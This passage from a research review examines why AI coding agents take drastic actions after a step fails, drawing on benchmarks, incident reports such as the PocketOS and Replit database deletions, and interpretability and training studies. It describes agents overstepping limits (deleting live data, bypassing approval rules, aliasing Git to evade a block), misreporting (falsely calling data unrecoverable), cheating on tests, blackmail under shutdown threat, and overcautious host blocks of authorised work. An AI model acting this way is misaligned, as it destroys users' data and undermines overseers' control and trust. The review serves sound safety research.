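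These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the agents did know the rule, since they answered "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. Most also tried the safe tool first. Agents that ended up using the forbidden tool had called the safe one 2.9 times on average. A model's general ability was almost unrelated to its score.

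Renaming the forbidden tool had a large effect on some models. o4-mini used the tool almost four times as often when the name no longer sounded dangerous, although the instructions still named the tool and listed the same consequences. o4-mini had therefore avoided the tool partly because of how its name was worded.

The effect of the urgent messages is harder to judge because longer runs give a model more chances to use the forbidden tool. The score counts a single use at any point, and a full run could last 156 turns, compared with 12 before the first message. GPT-4o used the tool in 4.7% of runs before any messages. If the messages had no effect and that chance stayed the same at each of the 13 stages, its score would have reached about 46.5%. Its actual score was 46.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, but its actual score was 77.8%, so the messages or the mounting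 failures must have made it more likely to use the tool.

### Temporary and permanent failures

The safe tool never worked in *PropensityBench*, so the results can't show how often the agents would have used the forbidden tool even if the safe one had worked. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to measure this in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* They gave seven newer, openly available models one task each in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The safe tool worked at once, worked after one retry, or failed permanently. A risky tool that the instructions warned against was available throughout.

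In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and task, agents used the risky tool more often when the normal one had failed permanently than when a retry would fix it. In the other three, the rate stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool in the cybersecurity task when a retry was enough, but used it in 42 of 102 runs after a permanent failure. In all 42, it had tried the normal tool first.

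A temporary failure made little difference. Up to the normal tool's first failure, the rate was the same in 15 of the 21 combinations whether the tool was about to work or return a retry request, and the differences in the other six could be due to chance.

Even when the normal tool worked at once, agents took the risky route at rates from zero to 77.8%, depending on the model and task. In the cybersecurity task, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.5 Pro often went straight to the risky tool. The tool list described it as something to apply under an authorised change request, which may have made it look permitted. Without a test in which the normal tool worked, this behaviour would have looked like a response to failure.

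Qi and colleagues also added eight kinds of pressure to the task instructions, with no consistent effect. After a permanent failure, stronger pressure left the rate unchanged in 97 of 168 comparisons, lowered it in 43 and raised it in 28. Each comparison had at most six runs per condition, so the study could have missed modest effects. The pressure also came in a single passage at the start, whereas *PropensityBench* sent increasingly urgent messages after the failures, so the two results don't contradict each other.

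Qi and colleagues cite similar evidence from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), in which blocking the honest route raised the rate of the behaviour under study by 15.7 percentage points, while high stakes had no comparable effect.

Telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced their use of the risky tool after a permanent failure in about three in five combinations. The effect was weak, but it suggests that agents may look more careful than they are when a test is obvious.

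### What the agent learns when something blocks it

The message an agent receives when it is blocked can make an unsafe second attempt less likely or more likely. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that tried to change a system using information that had gone out of date. A guard blocked the change, and in these cases no repeat was safe. The researchers varied only what the agent learned about the block.

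| What the agent learned | Tried the change again |
|---|---|
| The data had changed, plus a reading from a copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The data had changed, plus the true current state | 26.6% |
| A required condition no longer held, plus the true current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition no longer held, and the value that broke it | 1.6% |

The guard stayed in place, so these figures count attempts, not damage. The largest reductions came from giving the agent the true state and telling it that a condition had failed. Naming the condition lowered the rate by another 3.6 points, less than the five-point difference the researchers had specified in advance.

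Lian and colleagues found that agents mostly hold back after a plain refusal, but that many models keep pursuing the refused result when the refusal includes advice on how to continue.

### Why one overall rate would mislead

In the continuation audits, GPT-5.6 Terra overstepped in 94% of the sessions with a read-only file, 6% of those with only questions, and no more than 6% of those with a rejected login. The average is about one in three, which is far from the rate in any of the three situations. Adding the written rule about read-only files would lower the average to 4% or less without any change to the model.

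An average can also hide which model is safer. Each of the three models Lim and Neo tested had the highest rate in a different situation. In *PropensityBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool at similar rates before any messages (3.6% and 3.7%), but by the end Gemini had used it more than six times as often as Claude.

A clear prohibition stopped all violations by two of Lim and Neo's models, but the models in *PropensityBench* violated one in almost half of all runs. Lim and Neo used newer models, a single obstacle and at most three further exchanges. *PropensityBench* kept urging the agent to finish after the safe tool had failed. No experiment has varied these features one at a time with the same models, so we don't know how much each contributed.

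The tests also gave agents little credit for stopping. In *PropensityBench*, an agent could give up, but it then received a message to continue. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, if the failure was permanent and the agent never used the risky tool, the run could end only when the agent reached its limit of turns or calls. Agents might exceed their mandate less often if they could report the problem to someone and wait for an answer.

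Every blocked task in these studies left a questionable route open by design. In everyday work, many failures clear after a retry or leave the agent with nothing harmful to try, so an agent that oversteps in half of these tests would overstep after far fewer than half of its ordinary failures. Estimating the real rate would also require knowing how often a failure leaves a risky route open, which only records of deployed agents can show.

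## What happened when deployed agents caused damage?

Most public evidence about deployed agents comes from incident reports, often written by the person who lost the data. These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, but the better ones show what the agent was doing, what went wrong first and what it did next. Some well-known deletions were recovery actions that the agent took after a step failed. In others, the agent deleted the wrong thing during ordinary work.

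### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database with one request, in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's *staging* environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It then encountered a credential mismatch, meaning some login details didn't match what the system expected.

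The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs. The agent searched for one, found it in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway the deletion request. Railway's system carried out the request immediately.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It knew its task concerned staging, but it didn't check whether the live system used the same volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The rule didn't literally cover storage volumes, but the agent wrote that deleting one was far worse.

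Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete storage. According to Crane, every Railway token can do this. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that tokens can be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. Railway's reply contradicts Crane less than it seems to, because the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, not which operations it can perform. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion, but Crane could not have created one that only managed domains.

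On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane believed Railway had kept the newer backups in the deleted volume and lost them too. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made them look unavailable on screen, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery.

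The data was restored on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once Cooper became involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane's first post, which had more than 6.8 million views by then, described the loss as it looked before the recovery, so the lasting damage was much smaller than the post suggests. The rental companies still spent a weekend without their bookings.

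Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent the request. Crane reported the credential mismatch and the agent's explanation. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have made a statement.

The deletion had all three marks of a drastic action. It destroyed data, went beyond the agent's mandate, and was hard to undo. Railway already allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its dashboard, but not one made through the older API route that the agent used. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

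### Other damage that began with a failure

*Losing and Reclaiming Control*, independent researcher Ting Yan's analysis of public reports, gives more detail about the agent that deleted five project folders after failing to move them. The move failed because the destination folder wasn't empty. Earlier in the same session, the agent had used a safer, reversible command that moved files to the trash. The user's report is the only evidence for this sequence.

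An error message can suggest the harmful step. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 87 tables after being asked to change one field in a database. Database tools often stop and warn before a change that would destroy data, but their messages also name the option that overrides the warning, as in "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". The agent followed advice of this kind while the project's settings pointed to the live database. Following the error message was the right response in the upload example, where it meant correcting a date, but here it destroyed the data. Madden, who was writing for Prisma, a database tool company promoting a new version without these options, calls such cases failures of tools rather than agents. But the agent still chose the override, even though the warning stated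 what it would do.

Two users reported similar losses after connection problems:

- A Railway customer asked the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error (johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). The agent deleted the database and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. The disk had held about 400 megabytes of backups.
- A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity was trying to fix a problem with administrator access when the connection to the database failed. The user stopped the command and found the database empty, according to *Critical Bug Report*. The agent then wrote that it had tried to reset the administrator's password and had deleted all the tables by accident.

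Each report is one person's account. In the Antigravity case, the evidence linking the failed connection to the deletion also comes partly from the agent's explanation.

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is better known, but its trigger is less certain. Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without approval. According to the agent, the trouble began when some database queries returned no results. An empty result can be a correct answer or a silent failure, and the agent could have checked with another query. Instead it deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

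The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to Vanlightly. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

### Why "I panicked" doesn't establish the cause

When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it wrote that it had panicked in response to the empty queries. This explanation is weak evidence about why the agent ran the commands.

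A language model writes its explanation as it writes any other reply, from the text of the conversation. By then, this includes the rules, the commands, the missing data and a question from an upset user. The model can produce a believable account from these without any record of the computation that led to the deletion. People often say they panicked when they explain a bad decision, so a model trained on human writing may use the word whether or not anything like panic affected its choice.

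Some parts of such a statement can be checked. The host's log could show whether the queries came back empty, which commands the agent ran next and whether it inspected anything in between, but not whether it panicked. A log could also confirm the PocketOS agent's claim that it never opened Railway's documentation, but "I guessed" is an interpretation of its behaviour. The agent's list of the rules it had broken shows that it could match its action to the rules when asked, but it may not have considered them beforehand.

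The Replit agent's claim about the rollback shows that an agent can confidently make false statements about its own actions. Finding the cause requires experiments that change one condition and measure what the agent does.

### When the agent deleted the wrong thing

In July 2026 a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The developer gave it direct access to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The fullest account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), mentions no failed command before the damage.

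The agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command replays earlier changes in a *shadow database*, a disposable database that Prisma empties at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Madden explains that Prisma usually creates this database itself, but that users of some hosting companies have to supply one. The agent supplied the address of the live database, and Prisma emptied it.

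The damage affected all 22 tables. The site lost its user records, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools and the settings for 21 comparison pages. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old set of changes that Prisma replayed didn't include them. The agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

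The agent was allowed to change the database, and the developer had given it the access it used, but it misidentified the target. A rule to stop and ask after every error would not have helped, because no error appeared until the data was gone.

OpenAI found a similar mistake when it investigated reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the most common pattern in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `HOME`, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is. It then deleted the personal folder instead of the temporary one. This happened most often when the user had given the agent full access without an automatic review of its actions or a *sandbox*, which limits the files a program can reach.

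The deletion of 48,218 files reported in September 2026 also came from a clean-up operation. It took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which drew on a Reddit post that the developer later deleted. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, Claude Code had written a script that failed to recognise certain links between folders on Windows. A script that treats such a link as an ordinary folder can delete files elsewhere. The script also damaged the project's Git data, which could have helped to reverse the deletion.

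Damage can also stem from a mistake made before the agent starts work. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent's automation erased the network, services and database of a live course site. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support team.

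One more case falls between the two groups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, Claude Opus 5 made an error during a routine backup and, while trying to undo it, wiped a user's home directory that it had mistaken for a temporary backup. Nothing outside the agent had blocked the job.

### When an agent can't do what the user has allowed

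Agents can also stop at a boundary the user never meant to set. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes three cases in which the system blocked an action that a person had clearly authorised.

Some of these cases involved Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop coding agent. Users had given it full access and set its approval option to "never ask". They then authorised it to delete specific cache folders and files that they had already checked. The system rejected the commands before they ran, saying only "blocked by policy" without naming the policy. Users couldn't approve the action because they had turned approval requests off. One user reverse-engineered the application and found that a saved setting, not shown on the main settings screen, controlled whether the commands were blocked.

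In a related case, a user agreed to let the agent hand a review to another task. The system rejected the handoff because the user's consent had arrived in that task's output rather than in a direct message. The system stored the record of the denial only in temporary memory, so the user couldn't recover it later.

These blocks did less obvious harm than a deleted database, but they left the user with no way forward. They also complicate the lesson of PocketOS, because even when a user says "yes, delete that folder", the host may still block the deletion under its own rules. As with a "permission denied" error, the agent can't tell whether the block is deliberate. Reporting the exact message is better than looking for a way around the block, but it helps only if the user can find out which setting is responsible.

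### What collections of incidents can count

Two analyses from November 2026 gathered public incidents more systematically. Yan looked for cases where people lost control of a coding agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of failures, including chatbots that upset their users.

| | *Losing and Reclaiming Control* | Wang and colleagues |
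|---|---|---|
| Source | Public GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Two public databases of AI incidents |
| Records at the start | 1,161 | 3,754 |
| Records screened | 106 | 950 |
| Cases kept | 30 | 695 |

Yan chose cases with enough detail to reconstruct. A script ranked the issues, and Yan read 90 from the top of the list and 16 from an earlier search. This produced 30 cases from 24 separate technical problems. One person classified all the cases, and new kinds of problem were still appearing when Yan stopped reading.

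In 17 of the 30 cases, a control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the system enforced it. In five, the user had relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it. One user asked an agent to show a list of old notes before deleting them, and the agent deleted thousands of current ones. The instruction had no punctuation, and a commenter thought the agent could have misread it. Only three cases involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one of these, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands and then twice deleted a branch of the code.

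In 16 cases, people noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began. Attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six cases, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. Stopping an agent could also set off a new recovery action. When one user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits, the agent reversed them with a Git command that can discard unsaved work, without checking whether there was any.

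Yan categorizes the 30 cases by which boundary failed and where, but not by whether an earlier tool call had failed. The published counts therefore don't show how many cases were recovery actions and how many were other mistakes.

Wang and colleagues searched for incidents by product name, by a tag for AI agents and by words in the titles. They removed duplicates and excluded 255 candidates, for example because no agent was involved or no actual harm had occurred. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 both where people took part in each step and where agents worked more independently. Failures took different forms when agents had more independence. For example, some harmed people who had never used the agent. In one incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve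 changes to the live system, and a cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

The larger collection is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the sample. If those 280 were representative, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. The databases also overlap little. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 were in one database and 16 in the other, but only six were in both.

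Even a complete set of incident reports would not show how often agents cause damage after a failure. If an agent hits a credential mismatch, tells the user and waits for the right login before continuing, nobody writes a bug report. Thirty reported deletions could therefore come from three thousand failures or thirty million. Harmful actions can also go unreported if nobody notices them or the user restores a backup.

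Companies that run agents can see more than outsiders, but their public statements may also leave out how many sessions ended without damage. OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" about GPT-5.6, and Sottiaux described the conditions in which deletions were most common, but didn't say how many sessions ran under those conditions without users losing anything.

Whole sessions are a better starting point for a study than a collection of complaints. Yan points to research by Tang and colleagues (2026) on how misalignment between developers and coding agents arises and is resolved in 20,574 real sessions. But misalignment is a broader subject than recovery, since an agent can misunderstand a request even when every tool works. To estimate how often failures lead to drastic actions, researchers would need to mark every failed tool call in such sessions, including those the agent handled well,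 and record whether a harmful action was available and whether the agent took it.

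## Why do agents turn to drastic actions when a routine step fails?

Five things could explain why an agent takes drastic action after a routine failure. The agent may mistake a refusal for a fault, or misjudge what its next action will affect. Its training may have rewarded finishing the task more than stopping. Repeated failure may change how it behaves. Or it may recognise a limit and cross it anyway. In every case, a harmful action must also be available to the agent, and a language-model agent usually has more of these than an older planning program had.

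### A list of actions or a command line

A classical planner, like the one that controlled the Stanford robot, chooses from a fixed list of actions with stated effects. It can delete a folder only if the list includes a way to do so, and then it may well delete one, because any plan that reaches the goal counts as a success. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup. Klassen and McIlraith warn in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that people who write a goal often don't mention the side effects they would object to.

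Weld and Etzioni's remedy is a constraint called `dont-disturb`, which could, for example, forbid deleting any file that has no copy on tape. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If deleting a file would break the constraint, the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for another action. If there is no safe plan, it refuses the request. The comparison takes little computation, but it assumes that the description of every action lists everything the action changes and that the planner's information about the world is complete and correct.

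An agent with a command line can write a command that nobody anticipated, and the effects depend on files, accounts and connections that the agent may not have inspected. It also usually has no stated penalty for side effects to weigh against finishing the task.

Lian and colleagues encountered this open set of actions when they connected agents to a real file server. The host blocked an attempt to move a customer list into a folder whose contents an outside company collected every night, and the refusal message advised trying a second tool. In nine of ten runs, GPT-4o mini put the list in the folder anyway, each time using a third tool that wasn't mentioned in the rule or the advice.

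An open set of actions explains why a drastic action is available, but not why an agent would choose it over stopping.

### Mistaking a refusal for a fault

An agent that mistakes a refusal for a fault will look for another way to do the task, and will get round the rule without recognising it. If this explanation is right, agents should switch tools less often when the message makes clear that the action is forbidden.

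Lian and colleagues tested this with nine models and 43 simulated scenarios, such as making a storage folder public or paying an invoice without a second approver. In each scenario, one tool call failed, and another tool could produce the same result. They changed the stated reason for the failure and kept the rest the same. In some runs, they also added a sentence to the refusal suggesting the other tool. The table shows how often agents used the other tool in the 35 scenarios with everyday requests.

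| Model | Fault | No reason given | Refusal | Refusal with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 38% | 29% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 66% | 30% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 49% | 22% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 65% | 74% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53% | 55% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17% | 21% | 3% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21% | 30% | 4% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 50% | 18% | 17% |
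| DeepSeek Flash | 27% | 27% | 6% | 3% |

Every model switched less often after a refusal than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points. When the message gave no reason, models switched about as often as they did after a fault, so agents seem to treat an unexplained failure as something to get past. This supports the explanation for vague messages such as a read-only error. It also fits Lim and Neo's finding that a written rule stopped two of three models from getting around read-only files.

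Confusion is a poor explanation for the results in the last column, because the refusal still identified the host's policy as its source. Seven of the nine models nevertheless produced the forbidden result in 46 to 100% of runs. They may have treated the suggestion as permission. Across all 43 scenarios, agents that received the suggestion got round refusals of high-risk actions, such as turning off multi-factor authentication, about as often as refusals of medium-risk ones (62% and 60%).

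Another study, *Permission Denied* (2026), counted blocked operations while coding agents worked on restricted computers. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 blocked network operations, while runs that hit a limit on the agent's privileges averaged 1.4 operations blocked by that limit. A blocked connection looks much like an outage, so agents may have kept trying because they expected it to clear. But a single installation command can attempt several connections, so agents may have decided to retry fewer times than the network count suggests.

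### Misjudging what the action will affect

An agent can also understand every rule and still be wrong about what its command will change. The PocketOS agent, for example, treated a storage volume as part of the test system, although the live system depended on it. If this explanation is right, showing an agent the true state of its target before it acts should reduce harm.

The evidence for this comes mostly from incidents, and in one of them, the emptied website database, no earlier step had failed. A failure may still make the mistake more likely, because the agent abandons the steps it had planned and starts using commands and locations it hasn't checked. No experiment has yet measured how much a failure raises the risk.

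In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, showing agents the true current state cut unsafe second attempts by nearly half, which suggests that false information was one cause. Agents made the remaining attempts despite having correct information, so false information can't have been the only cause.

An agent may act on the wrong target because it has a false belief, such as that a folder is temporary, or because it never considered what the folder was. A preview of the command's effects could help in both cases, but if the agent had to request the preview, it would help only if the agent saw a reason to check. Neither problem explains why an agent would use a named colleague's login, since the agent can see whose account it is using.

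### Training that rewards finishing

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent gets no points for failing honestly but full marks for finishing the task by breaking a limit, training favours breaking the limit. More training of this kind should then produce more violations, even of limits stated clearly in the instructions.

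Moonshot has suggested that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 too proactive when it meets small problems or unclear requests. Lim and Neo's audits confirm that Kimi K3 oversteps, but they compared finished models that three developers had trained in many different ways, so they can't show whether training on long tasks is the cause.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested the cause by training copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, under different scoring rules. The model had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service, and the instructions always stated the limit. The model could finish the required work within the limit, but it scored higher by exceeding it. Shen trained one copy on this score alone and deducted a point from another copy for each attempt in which it broke the limit.

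| | Before training | Trained on the score alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the stated limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of the possible work done | 67.5% | 90.8% | 68.9% |

Training on the score alone nearly tripled the rate of violations. It also made the model more productive, so a developer who measured only productivity would have seen an improvement. Even when only a quarter of its tasks offered a violation that would raise the score, the model committed violations in 97.9% of its attempts at restricted tasks after 128 rounds of training.

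The experiment shows that rewards can teach a model to cross a stated limit, but because no tool failed in these tasks, it doesn't show that failure triggers the behaviour. Shen also notes that stronger models may start out safer, and that nobody has tested whether the effect of training grows with model size.

The rules in *RLVP* (2026) relate more closely to recovery, because one forbids repeating a request that was just refused. Models trained only on the final outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke such rules in nearly every episode. In a separate test with real shell commands, penalizing harmful actions reduced them from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, although the model rarely finished the tasks with or without the penalty.

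Instructions can push agents in the same direction as training. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on three tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one task, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit, but deleting every record it was allowed to delete was not enough, and the rest were under a legal hold. When the researchers told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and reminded it up to six times when it tried to stop, the violation rate rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. The only commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1%.

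Each reminder also gave the agent another chance to break the rule, so the wording doesn't explain the whole rise. The result from Lee and colleagues shows that pressing an agent to finish can change what it does when it gets stuck, though they don't claim that persistence from a prompt is the same as persistence from training.

### How repeated failure could change behaviour

Repeated failures could make an agent more likely to choose extreme options, much as pressure can for a person. Or they could have this effect because they are part of the conversation, and a model's output depends on everything in it. In either case, an agent would probably act more drastically at a blocked step after ten failures than after one.

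The best evidence for something like pressure comes from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. By comparing the average activity for each emotion, they found a pattern for each one. They could then measure how strongly the "desperate" pattern appeared while the model did other work, or add or subtract the pattern to see what changed, which is called *steering*.

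In one coding task, the model had to pass a speed test that no legitimate solution could pass. The desperate pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed and peaked around when the model chose to cheat. The model wrote a program that recognised the test's number sequences and applied a formula instead of adding the numbers. The pattern weakened once the tests passed.

Steering showed that such patterns can cause cheating as well as accompany it. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted the desperate pattern and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. The calm pattern had the opposite effect. The model cheated about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it. With the desperate pattern added, the model's text could look composed even as it cheated. Sofroniew and colleagues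 stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

The steering experiment doesn't show how much ordinary cheating comes from the pattern's natural rise, since the researchers set its strength themselves. Cheating on a test is also less serious than deleting a database. The desperate pattern's effects aren't limited to coding tests, since adding it in a fictional scenario led the model to attempt blackmail in 72% of runs. But that scenario involved a threat to shut the model down rather than a failing tool.

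*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) measured similar patterns without changing them. When the frustration or desperation pattern in a model's previous reply was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of misbehaviour were about 1.3 times as high, which would mean a rate of nearly 13% instead of 10%, for example. A judging model's ratings of frustration in the text did not predict misbehaviour, so a monitor that looked for upset language would miss the link.

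Experiments on agents give less consistent support. In *PropensityBench*, mounting pressure made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to use the forbidden tool but had no clear effect on GPT-4o. The agents that Qi and colleagues tested overstepped more often after a permanent failure, but that could be because they had no other way to finish the task.

The text of a failed call in an agent's context has a clearer effect, but it leads to repetition rather than drastic action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that tend to repeat a call they have seen fail. Telling the model not to repeat the call slightly increased the chance that it would, perhaps because the instruction had to include the call itself. An agent affected in this way would keep sending the same useless request rather than look for an administrator's password.

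*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the idea that models' fallback behaviour changes as they become more capable. When language models ran out of facts for a list, weaker ones repeated themselves and stronger ones invented entries. Those models only wrote text, but *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) studied coding agents and found that when they failed at complex tasks, they mainly fell back on unauthorised changes and deception. In bug fixing, it counted 155 unauthorised changes, 76 cases of deception and 60 of fabrication. These counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents stopped properly.

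### Recognising the limit and acting anyway

An agent may also recognize that an action is off limits and take it anyway. Lim and Neo cite a report from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on Git commands by giving Git another name. The renaming is hard to explain unless the model was responding to the block. Nearly all the agents in *PropensityBench* could also state, when asked, that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool.

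Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, looked for signs of this inside four openly available models. They wrote 24 kinds of task, such as exporting data or granting access, each in two versions that differed in one fact, for example whether a policy allowed the action. The agent therefore faced the same tempting action in both versions but was authorised to take it in only one.

After reading the deciding fact, Gemma-4 took the unauthorised action in 13% of episodes, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%. The researchers then trained a simple formula to predict these violations from a model's internal activity. The training data included the same actions in the authorised versions, so detecting a risky kind of action wasn't enough to predict a violation.

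They measured the formula's accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| When the prediction was made | Internal activity | Classifier reading the text | Language model reading the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent read the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
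| Just before the action, compared with all other actions | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Just before the action, compared with the same action when authorised | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The title *The Agent Knew* overstates these results. Just after the agent had read the deciding fact, its internal activity barely predicted what it would do. The formula's high score came after the agent had written its reasoning, when a monitor that read only the text performed equally well. By then the formula may mostly have been detecting a plan the agent had already written down.

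Accurate prediction also does not prove that the model recognised the action as forbidden. The formula only has to detect which fact the agent has read to distinguish an unauthorised action from its authorised counterpart, and a model can represent a fact internally without using it to make a choice.

Fayyazi and colleagues argue that the formula detects the agent's belief that it lacks authorisation. They point out that it gave no warning in a different test, where agents mistook an attacker's message for the user's request and so presumably believed they had permission. The formula also worked fairly well on kinds of task it hadn't trained on, with an AUROC of 0.81. But it could have missed the attacks simply because it didn't work on unfamiliar tasks. It began to detect them once the researchers recalibrated it on 29 examples.

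The agents' own statements may be better evidence. In published records of four older models acting as customer-service agents, the agents made a false statement that seemed to justify the action before 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules, and before none of the 667 permitted changes. This suggests that the agents had taken the rules into account in those cases, because a model that ignored a rule would have no reason to justify breaking it. But some of the false statements could be honest mistakes, such as a misread booking date, that led the agent to treat the change as permitted.

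The researchers also tried to prevent violations by restarting episodes just before an unauthorised action and steering the model if the formula raised an alarm. With Gemma-4, this cut violations at that step from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the violations prevented at that step occurred within the next six turns. Steering had not removed whatever in the conversation had led to the action. Checking every action, and asking an approver after the first alarm, worked much better and cut violations over the whole episode from 70% to 9%.

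None of these tasks required a tool to fail first. They show that agents sometimes act against information they have read, but not that failure makes them more likely to do so.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers can copy an agent's conversation, question the agent in one copy, and let the other continue undisturbed. They can then compare what the agent says about an action when asked with what it does. Each test below starts at the same blocked step, with the same tools and the same harmful action available.

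| Explanation | What to change or ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a refusal for a fault | Ask the copy whether the failure is a fault or a refusal | Agents whose copies answer "fault" commit most of the workarounds |
| Misjudging the effects | Show a preview of exactly what the next command would change | Drastic actions fall, although the rules and the failure are the same |
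| Training that rewards finishing | Train two copies of one model, and give credit for honest failure to only one | The copy without that credit acts more drastically after its very first failure |
| Repeated failure | Put no failures, three or ten in the earlier conversation, and fill the gaps with successful calls | Drastic actions rise with the number of failures when the length stays the same |
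| Recognising the limit | Ask the copy whether the user has authorised the action and what it would affect | The copy answers both correctly, but the original acts anyway |

Asking the copy about a rule may make it consider that rule, even if the original agent never did. A correct answer therefore shows that the information was available in the conversation, but not that the original agent used it.

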